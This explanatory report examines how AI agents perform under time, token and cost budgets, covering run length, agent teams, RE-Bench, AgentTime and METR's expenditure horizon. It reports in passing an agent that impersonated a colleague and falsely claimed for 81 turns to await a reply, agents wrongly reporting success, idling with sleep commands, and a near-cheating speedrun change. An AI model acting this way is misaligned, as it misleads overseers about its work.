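| Component | 24 hours | 6 hours | 96.9% | about 3 hours |
| Whole system | 24 hours | 6 hours | 77.3% | about 10 hours |

The last column probably explains most of the pattern. A typical agent working on a single operation was near its final score by the time a quarter run would have ended, so starting over three times lost little progress. An agent working on a whole system typically still had hours of useful work ahead at that point.

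The long run did better in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, but Claude did better with short runs on both single operations and one of the component tasks. On one component task, each model's long run was behind that model's best half-length run at 12 hours but passed it within the next two hours.

Each model had only one full-length run per task, so a lucky or unlucky run could change several of these results. The budgets were also equal only in GPU-hours, which covered experiments and scoring but not the models themselves, which ran through a paid interface. Later steps in a run tend to cost more, so the long runs may have used more inference compute. That would bias the comparison in their favor.

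In the main experiment, the top-ranked model changed with the budget. With a quarter of the time, Astra led Claude with an average rank score of 84.0 to 79.2 (100 means first on every task). Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0 at the halfway point and by 91.2 to 75.2 at the end, when it had the best result on 17 of the 25 tasks. The overall order of the six models stayed the same from halfway on, though the leader changed on three tasks.

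Late progress was common but usually small. The agent improved its best score in the second half of 135 of the 150 runs, with a median gain of about 3%, and in 33 runs the gain was over 10%. In 51 runs, it set a new best score after going at least a quarter of the budget without improvement. Stopping a run because its score had been flat for a few hours would have missed these gains.

#### Why a fresh start sometimes wins

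Other studies disagree about how much splitting a fixed budget among several runs lowers the best score. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) divided 256 steps among different numbers of runs on ten engineering tasks. Relative to a single run, the best score was 0.99 with four runs, 0.97 with eight and 0.91 with 16, so a modest split lowered it only slightly.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that repeated attempts helped on a machine learning task. Doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100. Spending the same hours on twice as many 6-hour sessions and keeping the best result worked better. They calculated that doubling the session length would work better at the budget they tested only if it raised the average by about 3.4 points.

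Extending a run doesn't help when the agent can't recover from an early mistake, but a new attempt starts without that mistake. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, raised the step limit for small models on desktop tasks from 15 to 100. Fewer runs stalled, but more ended with the agent wrongly reporting success, and the success rate hardly changed. Li and colleagues saw agents lose correct answers they had reached with a smaller budget. *ParaThinker* (2025) describes a similar problem, which it calls "tunnel vision", in language models without tools.

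Starting over discards what the agent has learned, such as which fixes failed and how the parts of a program fit together. Extra attempts tend to help more than a longer run when progress levels off early, results vary a lot between runs and there is a good way to check the results. A longer run tends to be better when each step builds on the last. METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent parts, so for an agent near its horizon, cutting runs short to pay for retries is probably a mistake. With enough money for several full-length runs, there is no need to choose. In *SEAR*, repeating full-length runs helped every model at three times the budget.

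### Teams of agents

Agents running in parallel can also share what they find. Wang and colleagues compared 100 agents working alone, in ten teams of ten, and as a single team of 100. Each agent was built on Qwen3.8-27B and ran for 12 hours. Teams had no manager, and their members posted what they had tried on a shared forum. In every case the best-scoring solution counted.

Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and their average score was 27% higher. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten smaller teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. Agents in large teams tend to copy each other and converge on one solution.

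A simple model explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Going from ten attempts to 100 therefore adds less than one standard deviation. On the machine learning task, a lone agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Sharing raised the average by more than the extra draws were worth. The model is rough, and it predicted the wrong winner on three of the 12 tasks.

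Teams can also make up for a weaker model. Wang and colleagues found that, at equal dollar cost, teams of the small model did better on four of eight tasks than five agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model. The frontier model's average score was high, but its scores varied little from run to run, so repeating it added little. Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what parallel teams can do. Their results depend on having an automatic scorer for every attempt, and are based on only 10 or 11 teams of ten agents per task.

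A team's results depend on how it is organised. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager who handed out the work, teams did worse than independent agents on all three tasks they reported. But *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams with a lead agent beat a solo agent on a benchmark where agents rebuild a program they can run but whose code they can't see. The teams cost three to seven times as much as the solo agent, and the main comparison was with only one solo agent, so it doesn't show whether three to seven separate attempts would have done as well.

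Most of the benefit came from having the extra agents investigate the program before the team wrote any code. A lead agent that delegated only this planning stage did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. Cheap models were good enough for the planning, but when they wrote the code, the team did worse than the lead working alone. Beyond four workers, adding planners still helped, but adding coders or testers did not. On a second benchmark, where the agents received the layout of the program in advance, delegating the coding helped most.

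## What changes when the limit is time on the clock?

Infrathon limited its agents by hours rather than tokens. Such a test involves the time a human needs for the task, the time the agent runs, and the time the evaluator allows, and these can differ widely. In early tests for *AgentTime*, a benchmark of how well agents manage their running time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch, which can take a human hours or days. GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after about half an hour, while Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and did better.

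METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent that works four times as fast as a human would finish a two-hour task in half an hour, so an eight-hour limit is very generous.

METR's comparison leaves out failed runs, which can be long because the agent gets stuck. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done. The paper also points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80, so a long run may mean that the agent is struggling rather than that the task is hard.

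### Converting hours into tokens

When time is limited, a model's speed determines how many tokens it can write. At 50 tokens a second, it can write 1.44 million tokens in eight hours (28,800 seconds), and 50 million would take about 11.6 days. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured about 80 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5.1. At that speed, it can write 2.3 million tokens in eight hours, and 50 million would take about a week. Agents write fewer tokens than this because they also spend time waiting for commands to finish.

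These figures cover only the tokens the model writes. A budget that also counts the tokens it reads runs out much sooner, because the agent rereads its transcript at every step. The made-up agent from the first section adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript at each step and writes 500 of them. It reaches 50 million tokens read and written after about 220 steps. By then it has written only 110,000 tokens, which takes 37 minutes at 50 tokens a second. If the scaffold keeps the transcript to an average of 65,000 tokens, the budget lasts for about 770 steps and a little over two hours of writing. A budget of 50 million tokens can therefore allow less than an hour of writing or more than a week, depending on whether the evaluator counts the tokens the model reads.

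Real runs show the same pattern. According to Codesota's *Gemini-3.1-Pro* page, the model averaged 2.86 million tokens, 57 tool calls and just under 14 minutes per task on AcademiClaw, a benchmark for agents. At 50 tokens a second, it could have written only about 41,000 tokens in that time. Nearly all the rest must have been text it read, at roughly 50,000 tokens per tool call. The site copied these numbers from the benchmark's documentation, so they are only a rough illustration.

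### Which limit stops the run?

When an agent has both a token limit and a time limit, the speed of its tools often decides which one it reaches first. Ignoring reading time, the number of steps that fit in a time T is

T / (w/s + d)

where w is the number of tokens the model writes per step, s is its speed in tokens per second, and d is the wait for each command.

Suppose the made-up agent has limits of eight hours and 50 million counted tokens. If its commands take five seconds, each step takes 15 seconds, and it runs out of tokens after about 55 minutes. If each step is a 20-minute experiment, only about 24 steps fit in eight hours, and the agent uses around 600,000 tokens. Doubling the model's speed would bring the agent to its token limit sooner in the first case and would hardly help in the second.

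*AutoDataBench* (2026) provides a real example of slow experiments. Agents had to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model, and they could only find out how hard a draft was by running that model on it. An agent built on Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes, mainly because the longer limit gave it time to test and adjust its drafts. The two setups differed in a few other ways, but those differences are unlikely to explain a nearly threefold gain. An evaluator who saw only the 45-minute score could easily have attributed it to a lack of skill.

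A time limit also doesn't cap total spending, because agents can run in parallel. At 50 tokens a second, 35 agents can write 50 million tokens in eight hours. METR's evaluations take about 1,000 runs, which in theory need only about a day. In practice, METR often has to restart some of them, and the whole process, including setup and human review, typically takes at least one to two weeks. Running agents in parallel saves less time when they share scarce equipment, such as a set of GPUs that can handle only one experiment at a time.

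### RE-Bench: humans and agents with the same hours

METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, is the best-known comparison of humans and agents under equal time limits. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine learning research, such as speeding up GPU code, running an experiment on how models improve with scale, and fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. The tasks had no fixed finishing point, so agents and humans could keep raising their scores as they worked. More than 60 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

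In a December 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, METR's Neev Parikh said METR chose time as the shared budget because it was simplest. A budget in dollars would have meant varying labour and computing costs separately. Humans and agents had the same GPUs for each attempt, at most six.

METR built the larger totals by sampling several independent attempts and keeping the best score (best-of-k), so no human or agent worked for 32 hours in a row. The agents' attempts lasted from 30 minutes to eight hours. The table shows what each total meant for a human and for an agent that made half-hour attempts. The results come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

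| Total time | Human score | Agent score with half-hour attempts | Result for the best agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | One person, two hours into the task | Best of 4 | Four times the human score |
| 8 hours | One person's full attempt | Best of 16 | Slightly below the human score |
| 32 hours | Best of four people | Best of 64 | Half the human score |

The curves therefore crossed between two and eight hours, probably close to eight. The agents, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops. Humans achieved little in the first two hours, while they were getting familiar with the problem, and then improved quickly. According to Parikh, 16 half-hour attempts did much better than one eight-hour attempt for all of these models. Even with 64 hours in total, the agents scored somewhat below humans given eight hours, despite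 using far more GPU time.

The human advantage at 32 hours is based on the best score from four people who each worked for eight hours, so it doesn't show that one person keeps improving for 32 hours. Part of the rise in the human curve comes from differences between experts. A single person with 32 hours could have scored higher or lower.

The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is probably also too large. The human scores at that point came from people who knew they had eight hours, and people with a two-hour deadline would probably have spent less time reading and produced something sooner. Agents respond to deadlines too. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave a machine learning agent different time limits with otherwise almost identical instructions. The agent's score at the same elapsed time varied significantly with the limit, which suggests that it changed how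 long it explored before settling on an approach. Performance in the first two hours of a long run can therefore differ from performance in a two-hour run.

Later models have done far better on RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives the share of successful runs in METR's time horizon data, where METR sets the pass mark at human performance. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 9% of the time, o3 19%, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. With only seven tasks, small differences mean little, and a newer model can score below an older one, as GPT-5.3-Codex (25%) did against GPT-5.

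Pass rates aren't comparable with the average scores in the 2024 study, and they don't show how far above the pass mark an agent got. But an agent that almost always matches human performance in a single run has probably eliminated the lead that humans had at eight hours. If the human and agent curves still cross, they probably cross well beyond eight hours. The newest models also pass RE-Bench too often for it to distinguish between them, unless evaluators go back to comparing scores.

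### Do agents use the time they have?

A time limit is a good measure of effort only if the agent keeps working until the end. Language models have no internal clock, so an agent has to check the time with a tool or work it out from timestamps in its transcript. AgentTime tests how well agents do this.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks in areas such as coding, computer use and research. They removed the benchmarks' time limits and told agents to work for a "full" period of a stated length. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, and the requested time typically quadrupled from one run to the next, as in 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest requested time was 60 hours. The main analysis covers 1,991 runs by three models, each at its highest reasoning setting and in its own company's scaffold.

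| Model | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | Median running time with no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18-fold | 12.1-fold | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77-fold | 5.0-fold | 6 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86-fold | 1.9-fold | 13 minutes |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about a third of the requested time. It responded much more to the requested time on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On five such benchmarks, its results imply that a request 16 times as long made it run more than eight times as long, compared with about 1.6 times on the other 13. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the scaffolds of Fable and Astra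 on 34 of the tasks, most of the difference between the two followed the model rather than the scaffold.

An agent that finishes on time may not have worked the whole time. Of the 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, the agent went back over earlier work in 74 and ran a sleep command in 14 after it appeared to have finished. Rechecking can be useful, but sleeping makes the run hours longer without improving the result.

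Between the shortest and longest time requests, the score stayed the same on nearly two-thirds of tasks, rose on about a quarter, and fell on roughly one in eight. Each agent did only one run per request, so some of the changes in both directions were probably luck. A few gains were large. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for an hour.

These results probably understate the effect of a strict time limit. The agents could ignore a request to finish quickly, and Fable usually did, so it often had enough time. In addition, almost a quarter of the tasks were exam questions, where an agent may have little left to do once it has an answer.

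Agents are also poor at predicting how long they will need. Most forecasts were too high, and the typical error was a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. After a run, the agents could usually say accurately how long it had taken, but only if the transcript contained clues such as timestamps. Without these clues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. Agents that misjudge how long their work takes will find it hard to plan around a deadline.

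Models also differ in how much of a real time limit they use. On the engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench* (2026), Astra and Sol used an average of 95% of the time limit, Fable 5.1 used 65%, and Inkling used 8%. The agents ended 91% of all runs by submitting a final answer. Two agents with the same time limit may therefore do very different amounts of work, and a longer limit would probably not help Inkling much.

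Agents can stop early and leave much of their budget unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs in which the agents could check their remaining time and money whenever they wanted. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. In one run, the agent tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then never changed its approach, although it had 110 hours left.

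Keeping an agent going doesn't guarantee progress either. In *ResearchGym* (2026), where agents worked on real AI research problems, gains typically levelled off after about nine hours. From then on, the agents spent more of their effort retrying, debugging and repeating similar experiments. Infrathon's agents, by contrast, often improved late in a 24-hour run, but they were newer models, and the scaffold prompted them to continue whenever they tried to stop. According to the PostTrainBench leaderboard, someone also manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the time was up.

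## What does an agent cost beside the human wage for the same task?

Tokens, repeated attempts and GPU hours all cost money, so an employer can compare their total cost with a person's pay for the same work. The simplest comparison is the cost ratio, the agent's inference cost on a task divided by what a human would earn for completing it. But an employer who needs a working result also pays for failed attempts and for someone to identify them. The cost per success, the expected spending for one correct result, includes both. With these expenses included, an agent whose inference cost is one-thirtieth of the human wage can save as little as a third of that wage.

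### The agent's bill

In the 200-step run from the first section, the model read about 40 million tokens, nearly all of which it had already read at the previous step. If the provider stores (caches) this repeated text and charges a tenth of the normal price for it, the cost of the run falls from about $81 to about $10. A cost estimate that ignores caching can therefore be several times too high. But providers usually store the text for a limited time, so an agent that waits an hour for each experiment may pay full price at every step.

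The agent's cost should also include failed attempts. If an attempt costs *a* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *a*/*p* on average, as long as every new attempt has the same chance of success. The average should cover all runs, including failed ones, since a run that gets stuck can cost more than one that succeeds.

Checking an agent's work adds to its cost. Kwa and colleagues timed this in their small test on METR's own code, where people graded solutions from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 as they would any proposed change. The code's maintainers took 3.5 minutes per solution on average, while contractors took 8 minutes and graded much less consistently. At $150 an hour, 3.5 minutes of checking costs $8.75, almost as much as the tokens for the 200-step run.

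Checking an agent's failed attempts can take longer than doing the task by hand. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. The models failed it in all 30 runs. Even at one minute per run, grading those failures would take 30 minutes, more than six times as long as the maintainer spent on the task.

Experiments can account for a small part of an agent's cost or most of it. Kwa and colleagues used about 2,000 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU, for the RE-Bench tasks in their 2025 study, and the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100-hours to run the models across the whole study. In METR's 2026 runs on a training-speed contest, described below, experiments cost far more than inference.

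### Whose wage, and whose hours?

Kwa and colleagues priced human work at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a Google engineer at level L4 divided by 2,000 hours. METR's more recent work uses $150, which matches a salary of $300,000 a year for a junior AI researcher. Most programmers earn much less. At $50 an hour, every ratio of agent cost to human cost would be three times as high as at $150. Including the employer's spending on benefits and management would lower the ratio.

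The number of hours matters at least as much. Another of METR's issues, a missing-file error in a data pipeline, took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer 5. At $150 an hour, the fix costs $202.50 if the contractor does it and $12.50 if the maintainer does. o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 on this issue, so an agent was capable of the job. Suppose the agent uses $1 of tokens and a maintainer spends 3.5 minutes checking the result. The total is $9.75, which saves $192.75 compared with the contractor but only $2.75 compared with the maintainer, even if the agent never fails.

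Time horizons are based on the contractor's hours, which are uncertain. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error would change the wage bill by the same factor.

Employers usually pay people even when they fail at a task, so a comparison that includes the cost of the agent's failures but not the human's is biased towards the human. For the HCAST tasks, METR kept 286 successful human attempts out of roughly 460, and used only the successful ones to set each task's length. The contractors' success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about 1.5 hours, though Kwa and colleagues think this is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early.

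The cost comparison in METR's March 2025 paper had the opposite bias. At the Google wage, Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of the human cost, or under about $14 per hour of human work. They concluded that agents could use much more inference compute and still compete with experts on price. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it covers models from early 2025 and before. It also left out the cost of failed runs and of checking the work, and most of the successes were probably on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues planned a broader measure that would combine the model's cost, its success rate and the effort of scoring.

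### A two-hour task at $150 an hour

Suppose a task takes a human two hours and costs $300 in wages. An agent's attempt costs $10 in tokens and succeeds half the time, and a person needs 15 minutes, or $37.50, to check the result. The agent costs 3% of the human wage if the employer counts only the tokens for one attempt. It costs 66% on average if the employer also counts the check and paying a human to do the task when the agent fails.

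| What the employer counts | Calculation | Cost | Share of the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one attempt | $10 | $10 | 3% |
| Tokens per success, with independent retries | $10 / 0.5 | $20 | 7% |
| Tokens and checking per success, with independent retries | ($10 + $37.50) / 0.5 | $95 | 32% |
| One checked attempt, then a human takes over if it failed | $47.50 + 0.5 × $300 | $197.50 | 66% |

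Free inference would only reduce the costs in the last two rows from $95 to $75 and from $197.50 to $187.50. Checking the work in five minutes instead of 15 would save more, reducing the original costs to $45 and $172.50.

Which of those two rows is more realistic depends on whether retries help. If tasks split into thirds as in the earlier GPT-5 example (always solved, never solved, solved half the time), the chance of success falls from one in two on the first attempt to one in six on a second attempt after a failure. The second attempt costs $47.50 and saves an expected $50, so it is barely worth making. A third would have a one in ten chance of success and would lose money on average. For this agent, the realistic cost is therefore close to $197.50.

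With a free and reliable automatic test, each extra attempt would cost only $10, and by the same calculation up to four tries would be worthwhile before handing the task to a human.

An agent is worth trying if a single attempt costs less than the wage it is expected to save. At $47.50 per attempt and a $300 wage, that requires a success rate above about 16%. The threshold is the same if the employer plans to retry until the agent succeeds, provided the retries are independent. Correlated failures reduce the savings, but the threshold for a first attempt stays the same.

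These calculations assume that the check catches every mistake. If it misses one bad solution in ten, and each missed one costs $1,000 to fix later, the cost with human takeover rises from $197.50 to $232.50. Human work contains mistakes too, so a full comparison would include their cost.

### Longer tasks and the half-life model

The agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so its cost per success grows faster than the wage. Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this in 2025. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of human work that the task contains, its success rate is

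p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds 50% of the time on a four-hour task, 25% on an eight-hour task and about 6% on a 16-hour task.

If an attempt costs a fixed share r of the human wage w·t, independent attempts have a cost per success of

r·w·t·2^(t/h)

The human's cost is w·t, the wage times the task's length. The agent's expected cost per success equals this when t = h × log₂(1/r), where h is the agent's time horizon and r is the cost of one agent attempt divided by the human's cost. At a cost ratio of 3%, the break-even task is about five horizons long. The agent succeeds on such a task about once in 33 tries, and 33 tries cost about as much as paying a human to do it once.

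The table applies this to an agent with a four-hour horizon and a cost ratio of 3%, at a human wage of $150 an hour. Its last column uses METR's logistic curve with b = 1 instead of the half-life curve. Neither cost column includes the cost of checking the agent's work.

| Human time | Human cost | Cost of one attempt | Cost per success, half-life model | Cost per success, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
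| 1 hour | $150 | $4.50 | $5 | $6 |
| 4 hours | $600 | $18 | $36 | $36 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $36 | $144 | $108 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $72 | $1,152 | $360 |
| 20 hours | $3,000 | $90 | $2,880 | $540 |
| 24 hours | $3,600 | $108 | $6,912 | $756 |

Under the half-life model, doubling the horizon extends the break-even point much more than halving the price of an attempt. Halving the price extends it by one horizon, from about 20 hours to 24, while doubling the horizon extends it to about 40 hours. Attempts would have to become 33 times cheaper to reach 40 hours through lower prices alone.

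The break-even point depends heavily on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. On METR's curve with b = 1, it is 32 horizons rather than five. Ord's half-life model implies that the 80% horizon is only 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR measured it as 4 to 6 times shorter. Success rates thus seem to fall more gradually than the model predicts, at least on tasks shorter than the horizon. But METR has too few long tasks to show whether an agent succeeds 3% or 17% of the time at five times its horizon, and the cost per success at that length depends almost entirely on which rate is right.

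The cost of checking the agent's work reduces the task length at which the agent breaks even. If checking costs 12.5% of the human wage, as in the two-hour example, each attempt costs 15.5% of the wage in total. Under the half-life model, the break-even length then falls from five time horizons to 2.7, or about 11 hours for the agent in the table.

The model also assumes that an attempt costs the same share of the human wage at every task length. Token use may grow a little more slowly than human time, but cost can grow faster if the agent rereads a growing transcript. If the cost ratio is 3% on a task one horizon long, the break-even task length is 3.3 horizons when cost grows with the square of task length and 5.8 horizons when it grows with the 0.7 power.

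The model assumes that every attempt runs to the end, even after a fatal mistake. An agent that noticed each mistake at once and started over would waste less, and its break-even task would be about 7.4 horizons long. Saving finished parts would help far more. In the half-life model, a 20-hour task costs $2,880 in tokens per success, but five separate four-hour tasks cost $36 each, or $180 in total. If checking each attempt costs 12.5% of the human wage for that part, the total rises to $930, still well below the $3,000 human wage for the whole task. This works only if the task splits cleanly and someone can check each part on its own.

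### The expenditure horizon

Many tasks have no single finishing point. A program can usually be made a little faster, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how far an agent fell short of the threshold or exceeded it. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for such problems called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a human and an agent achieve the same improvement on an optimization problem. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

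The definition works only if the agent starts ahead and the human later overtakes it, as happened on RE-Bench. METR explains this pattern with an "apple-picking" model. An agent can find only some kinds of improvement, just as a short person can reach only the lower apples. It finds those cheaply but then has few left to find, so running it twice doesn't double the gain. If an agent kept its lead at every budget, it would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if agents kept their lead this way across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

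#### The price of a 1% gain

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants can change the model's design and training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records, and training time fell from about 45 minutes to under two.

The contest's history doesn't show what agents cost. By April 2026, METR had counted four records that credit an AI agent alongside a human. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. But the teams behind these agents didn't disclose how much computation they used, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed before the successful ones.

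METR therefore had to estimate both sides. For the human side, two leading contributors recalled spending a total of 142 hours on six records, which gave a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates for those six records were too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58 and arrived at around 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

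This price includes time spent on failed ideas, which took up most of the contributors' time. One contributor explored for about 20 hours before finding the idea behind a 0.7% gain. The price leaves out contributors' general thinking and reading. METR's interview notes put one contributor's background work at about 500 hours over a year, although its main text describes this as several days. Spread over that person's 18 records, 500 hours would add 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average time reported for the six records. The price also leaves out GPU costs, but these were only $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records.

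A 1% gain cost much less early in the contest, about $200, because people mostly borrowed existing techniques. METR uses the later price, which stayed surprisingly steady while the training time fell from about three minutes to 1.5.

#### Six agent runs

METR then ran six agents, each built on a different model, ranging from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They started from record 78, which dates from March 2026 and has a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on inference and experiments together. If an agent tried to stop early, the scaffold prompted it to continue.

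Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its own setup, in which agents had constant access to the GPUs and probably used them inefficiently. If experiments make up 80% of a $10,000 bill, a cost ratio based on inference alone would include only $2,000 of it.

Many of the apparent gains vanished when METR retested them. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest is partly picking lucky runs. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If they had all been equally fast and the agent had timed each one once, the best would still have looked about three standard deviations faster than it really was. METR reran the promising solutions at least 40 times each. The gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Opus 4.8 kept a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

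After retesting, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of $0. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Opus 4.8 the highest. METR rounds the range to $0–3,000 in its summary. At METR's price, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a gain of about 4%, far more than any agent achieved. METR values all the human work in the contest at about $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone have had very little effect on the contest's progress.

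Some of the remaining gains weren't usable. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could go into the official code, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves usable speedups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, which humans would have produced for about $2,250 and $1,250. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some rejected changes came close to cheating. One froze part of the model just before the finish, which saved time only because the agent had tuned it to this exact target.

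#### How far to trust the dollar figures

The result depends heavily on the assumed price of human progress. METR recalculated the expenditure horizons of the two best models at three prices.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When the human price falls from $2,500 to $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks 27-fold and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of it. METR thinks its human price is more likely too low than too high, because it leaves out background work. But the wage could easily be below $150 an hour, and at $62.50 an hour, 16 hours of work would cost $1,000. The $14,400 figure is also above the $10,000 spending limit, so it must rely on extending the agent's curve.

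As the human price rises from $2,500 to $10,000, the expenditure horizons grow roughly in proportion, because by then the agents are finding little further improvement. An agent that never gets past a 1.5% gain can't have an expenditure horizon above $3,750 at METR's price, even if it runs for free, because a human would reach the same gain for that amount. Opus 4.8 is already close to this limit, so METR expects that a more efficient setup would make the runs cheaper without changing the horizons much. Longer horizons would have to come mainly from agents finding more improvements.

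The expenditure horizon can exceed the amount an employer should spend on an agent. Suppose an agent finds a 1% gain for $1,000 and then nothing more. Its expenditure horizon is $2,500 if a human needs that much to achieve the same gain. The employer should stop the agent at $1,000 and pay a human from then on, which saves $1,500. METR describes this "cost saving" as a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but prefers the expenditure horizon because the horizon is easier to explain and estimate.

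METR lists several other limits. The method suits problems with a clear score and steady progress, and much of AI research has neither. Earlier agents use up some of the easy gains. Record 72 came partly from an agent, so the agents that started at record 78 probably had fewer easy gains left to find. Developers may also have trained their models on the speedrun. METR suggests in one place that this would shorten the measured horizon and in another that it would make the agent look better than it is, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

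A related problem is that the models may remember past records. METR set aside an earlier batch of runs from record 12 because the models evidently knew some of the improvements people had made since. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none showed any knowledge of them. Even a result without such problems on NanoGPT might not carry over to the largest models, which companies train at a much larger scale.

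The results are also several model generations old. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. The lower cost would raise its expenditure horizon on NanoGPT only slightly unless Opus 5 also found improvements that Opus 4.8 missed.

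#### People working with agents

The expenditure horizon compares a human working alone with an agent working alone, though many researchers combine the two. METR expects a person who uses an agent wisely to do better than either alone, but earlier research has sometimes found that people did worse with AI help.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which people were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540. Getting the same result with Fable 5 therefore saves an employer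 money only if it adds less than $540 in token and experiment costs.

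## How can a gain from a better model be told apart from a gain from more spending?

An agent's cost per task can rise because its tasks get longer, or because it spends more for each hour the task would take a human. Ryan Greenblatt drew this distinction in February 2026 in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If a human earns $150 an hour, an agent that spends $3 on a one-hour task and $24 on an eight-hour task costs 2% as much as the human on both. If the agent spends $24 on the one-hour task, it costs 16% as much as the human. Greenblatt counts only this kind of increase, in spending relative to human cost, as inference scaling.

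The distinction matters because only gains from a better model can continue indefinitely. If a horizon doubles while the ratio of the agent's cost to a human's stays constant, it can double again without the agent becoming expensive relative to a person. Gains that come from raising that ratio end, at least commercially, once the agent costs as much as the human.

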